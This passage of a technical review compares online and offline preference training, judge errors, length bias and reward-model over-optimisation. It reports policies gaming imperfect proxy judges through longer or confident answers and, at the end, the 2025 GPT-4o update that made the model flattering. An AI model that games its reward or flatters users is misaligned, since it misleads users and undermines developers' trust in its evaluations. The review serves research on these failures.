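| Online data cover more answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | The win rate stayed low |
| The proxy judge ranks pairs better than an offline policy can | Compare offline policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | Accuracy did not predict the win rate |
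| The loss pushes down rejected answers as well as raising chosen ones | Only imitate the better of two answers | The gap remained, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small hardware differences. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavy shuffling lowered it considerably. Since the answers were the same and only their order changed, the policy seems to learn most from an answer when it is close to producing that answer itself.

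This does not rule out coverage as an explanation. When the policies were trained only to imitate the better answers, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data also came closer to online performance on two of three tasks. How much coverage matters seems to depend on the loss and model size.

In a further test, offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the policy before preference training. Pairs in which both answers came from much later in training were less useful, even though the answers were better. Stored feedback can therefore be fairly current when training starts and become outdated as the policy changes.

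### How fresh do the answers need to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the cleanest recent evidence on the age of answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers, and kept the judge for each task fixed. Even the offline run used answers from the starting model rather than from other models, so the runs differed only in how far the answers lagged behind the model being trained.

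| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

The first two columns show accuracy on mathematics problems. The others show scores on open-ended instructions, judged by GPT-4-1106 for AlpacaEval 2.0 and by GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. The mathematics and instruction-following runs used separate training data.

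Offline DPO improved the model about half as much as fully online DPO. On Math500, for example, it added 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. An automatic check scored the answers, so a judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference. The most plausible cause is that the starting model's answers became less relevant as training went on.

Lanchantin and colleagues found little benefit from refreshing the model after every update. On mathematics, refreshing it every 100 updates worked just as well. On open-ended instructions, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, but refreshing every 5 or 10 came close to fully online training on AlpacaEval 2.0. Conventional rounds can be about three times as long as the 100-update interval. The experiment doesn't show how far beyond 100 updates the interval can grow before the advantage over never refreshing disappears.

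The size of the gap on open-ended instructions is less certain. The reward model used as the judge tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the answers grew longer during online training. To limit this effect, the team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2.0 also corrects for length. All the runs started from the same kind of model, so the results may not apply to weaker ones.

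### When stored answers work better

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found the clearest exceptions in weaker models. They trained several models for two rounds and tried every combination of fresh answers and stored answers from UltraFeedback. The same judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so differences between judges could not distort the comparison. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

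| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Stored | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Fresh | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

For Llama-3, fresh answers were better in both rounds. Zephyr, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, gained more than twice as much from stored answers as from fresh ones in the first round. After that round, fresh answers added 12.51 points, while another round of stored answers added 3.00. Zephyr finished 14 points higher when it started with stored answers than when it used fresh ones throughout.

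Phi-2 did slightly better with stored answers, but this is weak evidence. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and all of Phi-2's scores are within 2.3 points of each other. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is clearer. Two rounds of stored answers raised its score from 5.41 to 9.27, while two rounds of fresh answers raised it only to 5.75. Pythia-6.9B also did better with stored answers, but never scored above 3.

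Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. Early on, the model rarely produces a good answer, so the judge often has to choose between two poor ones. Varied stored answers can show the model what the judge prefers. Later, once the model can produce good answers, high-quality examples help more than variety.

To test this, the team trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers added 5.41 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers and less than half as much as the stored set. After a round of stored answers, they added 8.55 points. Zephyr's own answers still added about four points more then, so quality alone may not explain the advantage of using them. The gains from Llama's answers also qualify Tang and colleagues' finding that good answers from a very different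 policy hardly help.

The paper proposes a simple test for choosing the training data. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two answers from the current model with each of two from the stored set. If the current model wins most of the comparisons, it is trained on its own answers. Zephyr won 40% before training and 66% after a round of training on stored answers, so the test correctly predicted that fresh answers would become more useful.

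The rule is only a rough guide. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, yet stored answers still helped more in the next round. The rule failed more badly with SLiC-HF, the study's other training method. Llama-3 won 66% of the comparisons after a round on stored answers, but training on its own answers then cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%.

A good enough stored dataset can also remove the need for fresh answers. Tajwar and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, found no clear gain from online training when the highest-scoring answers already lay within the stored data, as expected from the coverage argument.

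### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

Zhang and colleagues showed in their 2026 study of preference distillation that a better judge could account for part of the online advantage. They asked why iterative DPO should beat offline DPO when both learn from the same stored preferences. A judge trained on those preferences cannot add information, but it may extract the information they contain better than DPO does.

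A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit preference model, because its log-ratios can rank two answers. Iterative DPO usually adds a separate reward model as an explicit preference model. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. When they sampled between 2 and 16 new answers per prompt, the explicit model was better at identifying the best and worst answers.

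The implicit model may do worse because it is flexible enough to memorise noise. In another experiment, when the team assigned the preference labels at random, the implicit model learned them almost perfectly, while the explicit model did no better than random guessing. In the 1.4-billion-parameter language model they used, the implicit model's output layer has about 103 million parameters, compared with about 2,000 for the explicit model's.

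The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger gold judge supplied the original labels and scored the results. Offline DPO trained on all the stored pairs. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new answers per prompt. Each win rate below is an average over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers.

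| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69 |
| Iterative DPO with the implicit judge, round 3 | 66.76 |

Iterative DPO did not overtake offline DPO until the third round. It finished 9.4 points ahead with the explicit judge but only 3.5 points ahead with the implicit one, so nearly two-thirds of the advantage in this experiment depended on the better judge. The split is approximate because it comes from one small-scale setup, but it shows that a gap between online and offline results can reflect the quality of the judge as well as the value of fresh answers.

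Fresh answers can also do harm when the judge is poor. When the team reversed 45% of the preference labels, the judge had little to learn from them. Offline DPO still performed about as well as the starting model, but iterative DPO got worse with each round, and by the third it won only 16.76% of comparisons with the starting model. With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO kept its lead over offline DPO, with an average win rate of 54.40% compared with 49.13%.

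The team's method, DP3O, is meant to provide the benefit of the explicit judge without generating new answers. The judge assigns each stored pair a probability, and the policy learns from both that probability and the original label. If the judge gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of being better, the policy can train towards 0.8 instead of complete certainty. DP3O reached 67.95%, about halfway between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO, although it was 4.7 points lower in this experiment.

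### What fresh feedback costs

Fresh answers give better results but take more time. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 and iterative DPO 2.67. The iterative run had to generate and score about 37,600 answers. People scoring them at one minute each would have needed more than 600 hours. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) attributes Guo and colleagues' use of a language model as the judge to the prohibitive cost of human feedback.

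A strong model can also be too expensive to use as the judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. Opus could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per assessment. Training directly on its scores was the benchmark for the best possible performance, but the paper calls this impractical for language model training. Haiku itself therefore served as a cheaper proxy judge, guided by written feedback from Opus.

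Developers can also use fewer new answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes mixing stored data with a single batch of answers that the policy generates before training starts or resumes. This avoids repeated calls to the judge during training, but the new answers gradually become outdated too.

Another option is to keep generating answers but refresh the answer-generating model less often. Between refreshes, many machines can write and score answers in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the time saved to grow with the interval and to matter most for large models, for which generating answers takes especially large amounts of computation. Their mathematics results suggest that refreshing the model only every 100 training updates need not reduce accuracy, but the instability on open-ended instructions means that developers have to find a safe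 interval for each task.

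## For how many rounds do the gains last?

Most published runs are too short to show how long the gains last. Researchers usually stop after two or three rounds, often while the score is still rising. Some runs level off within five rounds, but the training method and benchmark affect when this happens.

How the gains change from round to round matters as well as how many rounds they last. Shrinking gains may still justify the computation they require. If the score is flat, further rounds waste computation, and if it is falling, developers should return to an earlier model.

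The table below combines four runs from earlier sections with newer evidence. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares three training methods that use the same judge, and *S-SPPO* (2026) tests a variant of one of them. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) modifies DPO to penalize long answers. Two studies used automatic checks as the judge. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) trained models on problems with known answers, and *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained them to write programs. AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length unless marked "raw".

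| Source | Policy and method | Judge | Evaluator | Before | After each round | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA2-chat-13b, CUT | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval | 81.09 | 89.75, 90.23, 91.04, 91.68, 90.68 | Flat by round 5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, DPO | The policy | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | – | 9.94, 15.38, 20.44 | Ended while rising |
| *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* | Mistral-7B, SPPO | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.11 | 24.79, 26.89, 28.53 | Shrinking gains, ended while rising |
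| Same study | Llama-3-8B, SPPO | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.92 | 31.73, 35.15, 38.77 | Ended while rising |
| Same study | Mistral-7B, DPO | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.11 | 23.81, 24.23, 22.30 | Flat after round 1 |
| Same study | Mistral-7B, IPO | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.11 | 23.78, 21.08, 20.06 | Decline after round 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenChat-3.5 (7B), DPO with length penalty | Starling-RM-34B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.7 | 29.4, 42.1, 50.5 | Ended while rising |
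| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, imitating correct answers | Known answers | GSM8K | 41.60 | 53.91 after round 5 | Flat after 4 or 5 rounds |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, DPO | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.59 | 34.04, 44.52 | Ended while rising |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, DPO | Reward model | Larger gold judge | – | 41.24, 61.84, 72.69 | Ended while rising |
| *S-SPPO* | Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 24.28, 28.22 | Rising in round 2 |
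| Lin | Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | Program tests | Program tests | – | 11.8 after round 10 | Decline |

In seven of the twelve rows, the last score is the highest, so those scores show no plateau. Yasunaga and colleagues ran ten rounds, more than most.

The amount of training in a round varies between papers. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 instructions per round, while the SPPO runs used 20,000 prompts. Each of Lin's ten rounds lasted 20 updates, so all ten together had fewer updates than one round in the style of Dong and colleagues. Levelling off "after three rounds" can therefore mean levelling off after very different amounts of training.

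### A model that judged its own answers

Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid the limits of a fixed judge by letting the judge improve along with the policy. They ran three rounds, but only the second and third trained the model on its own judgments. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers.

Each of those rounds added about five points on AlpacaEval 2.0. On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred the second model to the first 55.5% of the time and the first to the second 11.7% of the time, with ties on the rest. The third model beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers also judged each model against a supervised baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and later models had a larger advantage.

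The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although it received no new grading examples. The earlier training on human grading examples had a larger effect, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Longer answers make these gains harder to interpret. The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. The process also relied partly on an outside judge, since the team used Claude 2's comparisons of saved checkpoints to decide when to stop training in each round.

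The team expected the improvement to level off eventually, but they ran only three rounds in one setting. Their scores don't show whether a judge that improves with the policy delays the plateau.

### One judge, three training methods

The study that introduced self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) kept the judge fixed and varied the training method. In each round, Mistral-7B wrote five answers to each new prompt. PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, ranked them, and the model was trained on the best and worst. The methods were SPPO, iterative DPO, and IPO, which trains the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value.

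SPPO estimates the chance P that an answer beats a typical answer from the current policy. It then minimises

(log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η × (P − 1/2))²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round and η is a positive constant. If an answer wins half the time, its target is no change in probability. Answers that win more often should become more likely, and those that win less often should become less likely. Because each answer has its own target, SPPO discourages the drop in the better answer's probability that DPO's loss allows.

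After the first round, SPPO, DPO and IPO were within about a point of each other. By the third, SPPO was 6.2 points ahead of DPO and 8.5 ahead of IPO. All three methods used the same judge, so the judge's errors cannot fully explain where gains stop. They could still contribute if DPO and IPO are more sensitive to them than SPPO is.

Some of the changes between rounds are small enough to be noise. For two scores near 24%, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points if their errors are independent. DPO's changes after the first round (+0.42 and −1.93 points) and SPPO's last gain (1.64 points) are all smaller than that. With Llama-3-8B, SPPO's gains did not shrink between the second round (3.42 points) and the third (3.62 points).

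IPO's length-corrected score fell by 3.72 points, about 1.8 standard errors, but its raw win rate rose from 20.77% to 22.47% as its answers grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. The paper's text gives IPO's best score as 25.45, which matches none of the three IPO scores in its table.

Even runs of the same method can end at different scores. The company Snorkel had already trained the same Mistral model for three rounds of DPO with PairRM as the judge. Its model scored 26.39, about four points higher than the DPO run in the SPPO study.

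PairRM could still pick out better answers after SPPO's last round. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised Mistral's score by 3.92 points after round one, 4.34 after round two and 3.60 after round three. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect after their third round, when letting their judge choose the best of eight answers raised the score from 50.5 to 58.7. Both runs therefore ended while the judge could still give useful feedback on the policy's newer answers.

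### Longer answers

A judge's slight bias toward long answers can have a large effect over several rounds, because each round starts from a policy that already writes longer answers. Liu and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters. After three rounds of DPO, they averaged about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and some contained meaningless repetition. The model's win rate was 57.6% before correcting for length and 45.5% after.

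To prevent this, the team added a length term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × M + α × L).

Here M is the usual gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. L is the length of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, in tokens, and α was 0.02. At the start of a round, M is zero. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, α × L is 2, and the pair has a weight of about 0.12 in the update. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is about 0.88, roughly seven times as much. Without the length term, both pairs would have a weight of 0.5.

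The first round used stored answers and no penalty. The next two rounds added the penalty, and answers stayed near 2,000 characters while the corrected win rate rose from 29.4% to 50.5%. Large gains over several rounds therefore don't require answers to keep getting longer.

Other benchmarks showed less improvement, so whether the gains appear to rise steadily or level off early depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, the model scored 22.1% after a single pass of DPO on the stored answers, 20.7% after three rounds with the length penalty, and 18.1% after three rounds without it. The two later rounds added 21 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but none on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the model trained with the penalty scored 7.02 out of 10, compared with 6.50 after the single pass.

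Dong and colleagues saw a similar disagreement between benchmarks. Three rounds raised their model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.2% to 31.3%, while offline DPO reached 22.5%. When they subtracted a small amount of reward for each character, the score rose further, to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. They suspected that Arena-Hard scores are biased towards long answers. That explanation fits the results of Liu and colleagues less well, because the model with the longest answers had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the three.

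### Single runs, checkpoints and evaluators

The sampling errors above cover only the choice of test prompts. Repeating the same training can change the result much more. Lin compared ordinary training with CARE, a method that uses the results of earlier rounds to decide which checkpoint to keep and how long to train next. After three ten-round runs of each method with Qwen-2.5-7B, CARE appeared to finish 14.1 points ahead. After two more runs, its lead was only about two points, because a single unusually good run had produced most of the earlier gap.

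Most of the other curves in the table appear to come from one training run each, so a gain or drop of two or three points between rounds could easily disappear if the run were repeated.

The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. In one continuous run, Lin used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to train Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200, even though the data and the goal stayed the same.

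Scores also rose and then fell within rounds. In a test with three rounds of 50 updates, the model reached at least 96% in each round but finished them at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin then tried starting each round from the previous round's best checkpoint and stopping it soon after the point where the previous round had peaked. Over ten rounds of 20 updates, this gave an average final score of 22.2%, compared with 11.8% for ordinary training, but the 22.2% comes from only three runs.

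This run used reinforcement learning on a small set of tasks, so such a steep collapse may be less likely with DPO on varied prompts. But DPO studies also choose checkpoints, often with the same judge used in training. In the SPPO study, PairRM labelled the training answers and also selected the training settings. GPT-4 then provided a separate evaluation.

Separate evaluators have their own problems. Dong and colleagues' model scored 31.3% with one configuration of the GPT-4 evaluator and 37.2% with another. That difference is larger than most of the gains between rounds in the table, so scores from different papers are difficult to compare. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 for both training and evaluation, and scores on their benchmark were close to the ceiling. AlpacaEval 2.0 leaves more room for improvement because its opponent is much stronger.

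### When other abilities fall

A model's score on the main benchmark can rise while its performance elsewhere falls. Wu and colleagues call this self-improvement reversal. They trained three models on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. In each round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and the team compared these with the known answers. They then trained the model to imitate the correct answers, trained it with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or alternated between the two methods.

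Accuracy generally rose for several rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five. To see what had improved in Mistral-7B, the team took the problems that only later versions had solved and gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. Later rounds seem mainly to have made correct answers more likely, without giving the model many new abilities.

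This evidence is weak for the general-knowledge questions. They are multiple choice with five options, so a random guesser would find the right answer within ten attempts about 89% of the time. The results are more informative for mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

The model's answers also became less varied with each round in their wording, their meaning and, for mathematics, the equations they used. This happened for both correct and incorrect answers.

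The last test was whether training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, helped with unfamiliar algebra. Imitation and the alternating method lowered accuracy. DPO raised it but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO helped with simple problems at the expense of difficult ones.

Their measure doesn't prove this, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest problems:

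disparity = (easiest − hardest) / easiest.

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 22% on the hardest, disparity rises from 0.67 to 0.71, even though the model has improved on both. Only a fall in accuracy on the hardest problems would show that the model had become worse at them.

Several of the chat-model runs show a clearer loss. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2.0 and GSM8K scores after the first and third rounds.

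| Run | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 9.94 → 20.44 | 60.27 → 57.70 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 24.79 → 28.53 | 43.82 → 42.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 31.73 → 38.77 | 75.44 → 74.91 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 23.81 → 22.30 | 40.33 → 32.30 |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.4 → 50.5 | 73.69 → 65.81 |

GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so the small declines with SPPO could be noise, but the drops of about eight points in the last two rows are too large to be noise. Training on general chat prompts may give a model too little practice at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest this for their run because their prompts contained few reasoning tasks.

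The loss does not always occur. Dong and colleagues included reasoning problems among their prompts, and their model's GSM8K score rose from 74.2 before preference training to 80.7 after three rounds. Other settings they tried reached 44.84% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 31.3% for their main result, but they rejected those settings because scores on academic tests dropped significantly. They used human evaluation to help choose the model they presented.

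*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a routine check for such losses. Its training system scores every checkpoint on the current target benchmarks and on a fixed "anchor" set that represents the original goal. The system keeps a change if either score rises and the anchor score doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance. The anchor set also makes early and late rounds comparable when the other benchmarks change.

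### Repeated rounds in production

Companies that train commercial models also repeat these rounds, but their accounts are hard to use as evidence for a plateau because so much changes between rounds. If Bai and colleagues' policy improved after a weekly update, for example, the cause could have been fresher answers, a better reward model or more data.

Dong and colleagues describe similar variation in Meta's Llama 2 project. Like Anthropic, Meta combined stored data with data collected during training. To get more varied answers to compare, Meta adjusted the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, while Anthropic used models saved at different stages of training. These details help explain how the rounds worked, but they do not isolate the effect of adding another round.

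A developer's decision to stop is also weak evidence that the gains have run out. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with best-of-n fine-tuning, DPO and PPO before releasing it. Three rounds of SPPO with a very small judge then raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 22.92 to 38.77, so the released model had not reached its limit on this benchmark. Meta may have had other goals, or may have stopped because of cost or a release date.

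Developers with a live product can also learn from what users do, such as whether programmers accept a suggested line of code. This provides far more feedback than paid raters could, and the feedback comes from real tasks. But the acceptance rate can rise because the model leaves out doubtful suggestions, even if the code it writes is no better. The rate can also stay flat while the model improves, if users start giving it harder work.

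To detect a plateau, a company would have to keep an older version of its model running and assign users at random to the old or new one. If each new version beat its predecessor by a smaller margin, until there was no difference, the gains would have levelled off for those users. To find the cause, the company would have to vary the judge, the data and the training method separately in further experiments.

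## How can a judge's errors bring the gains to a stop?

A judge that makes random errors still picks the better answer more often than not, but its choices carry less information as the policy's answers become more alike, which slows the gains. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, can reverse the gains because the policy also learns that bias.

### Random errors

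Suppose one answer is better than another by d on the Bradley-Terry scale, and an unbiased judge picks the better one with probability q = σ(d). When the judge is right, the chosen answer is better than the rejected one by d. When it is wrong, the chosen answer is worse by d. On average, the chosen answer is better by

q × d − (1 − q) × d = (2q − 1) × d.

| True difference d | Judge's accuracy q | Expected gain per pair |
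|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

With a perfect judge, the gain would equal d and fall tenfold from the top row to the bottom. With this judge it falls about 76-fold, although the judge has not changed. For small differences the gain is close to d²/2, so halving the difference cuts the gain to about a quarter.

Bai and colleagues reported that agreement fell from 74% on early answers to 67% on later ones, which gives a rough idea of the effect in practice. If all the pairs in each group were equally far apart, and Bradley-Terry noise explained every disagreement, the difference within each pair would be 1.05 for early answers and 0.71 for later ones, and the expected gain per pair would fall from 0.50 to 0.24. Part of the drop in agreement may instead come from a reward model that was less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

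A less noisy judge delays the slowdown. If q = σ(2d), the gain at d = 0.5 is 0.23 instead of 0.12. Developers can also collect several judgments of the same pair and take a majority vote. If each judgment has an accuracy of 0.55, the vote needs about 140 independent judgments to reach an accuracy of 0.88. Repeated judgments from one language model are rarely independent, so voting will usually help less than this calculation suggests.

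### Systematic errors

Suppose the judge also adds 0.5 to its score for the worse answer because that answer is longer. The judge's accuracy becomes σ(d − 0.5). The expected gain is still 1.27 at d = 2, but it is zero at d = 0.5 and −0.03 at d = 0.2. Once the bias exceeds the true difference, the judge picks the worse answer more often than the better one. Taking a majority vote over more judgments then makes the wrong choice more likely. At d = 0.2, a majority of 140 judgments would be wrong about 96% of the time.

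Flattery and confidence can have the same effect. A judge that favors confident answers may prefer a confident claim that trapped air bubbles make ice float to a correct but hesitant explanation of density. Early in training, when many answers are plainly bad, the true differences in quality are large enough to outweigh this preference, but later they may not be.

A bias can also favour the better answer. If length had nothing to do with quality, the longer answer would be better half the time, and the judge's mistakes would largely cancel out. At d = 0.2, the average gain would still be about 0.02. But every round would also teach the policy to write longer answers, and eventually the extra length would make them worse.

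### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy keeps training against a fixed, imperfect judge. They used a gold judge with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose at first and later fell.

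For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = D × (α − β × log D),

where D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the penalty coefficient from earlier formulas. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these scores:

| Distance D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
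| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.98 |

If each round moved the policy one unit further, the gain would be close to zero in the third round and negative in the fourth. A fixed judge could therefore produce a plateau like those researchers report, even if nothing else went wrong. The calculation is not evidence about real runs, because other constants would put the peak elsewhere.

Noise alone cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of any rise in the proxy score that reflects real quality is then

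variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If true quality and the proxy's errors vary equally across answers, half of the rise in the proxy's score reflects a real improvement. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation of their true quality halves, that share drops to a fifth. The share never becomes negative, so true quality should keep rising, however slowly. The team attributes the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any in the data.

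Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The same curve predicts a higher final gold score if developers retrain the reward model each round. If the policy covers a total distance D in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, the final score is β × D × log k higher than with a single proxy. In the example above, five rounds would end at 5.0 instead of 0.98. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which is doubtful if later answers are harder to judge. Noise also lowers α, and new proxies don't remove that loss.

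Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates instead of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A length correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so length is evidently only one of the features a policy can exploit.

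### How random mistakes become fixed ones

Random mistakes by human raters can turn into systematic errors once a reward model learns from them. Raters who compare the same pair again may correct an earlier mistake, but a frozen reward model that has learned the mistake gives the same wrong score every time, and the policy can exploit that error.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy under realistic noise. They reversed 25% of the gold judge's labels because human raters typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, so an answer could no longer earn a high reward just because one model overrated it.

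With best-of-n sampling, using the lowest of the five reward models' scores practically eliminated over-optimisation, whether or not some labels were reversed. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when some labels were reversed. With PPO, using the lowest score worked with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

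The remedy depends on the models disagreeing. If the raters favour long or flattering answers, all five models are likely to learn that preference, and even the lowest of their five scores will reflect it.

### Limited information in the comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on what any policy can gain from a given set of comparisons:

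true gain ≤ τ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the limit, so for a given number of comparisons, moving the policy further stops helping once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM).

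The logarithm makes the limit rise very slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 0.5, the limit is about 4.45τ for 20,000 comparisons and 4.80τ for 100,000. Four more rounds of 20,000 comparisons would therefore raise it by only 8%, even with an unbiased judge.

The team checked the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, including when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

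This result may not carry over fully to online training. The theory assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Online rounds use earlier feedback to produce better answers to compare, so a new comparison could be worth more than the formula allows. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also selected from sampled answers rather than training a policy.

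### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A systematic error of this kind reached the public in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model did well in standard evaluations, and users in small-scale tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

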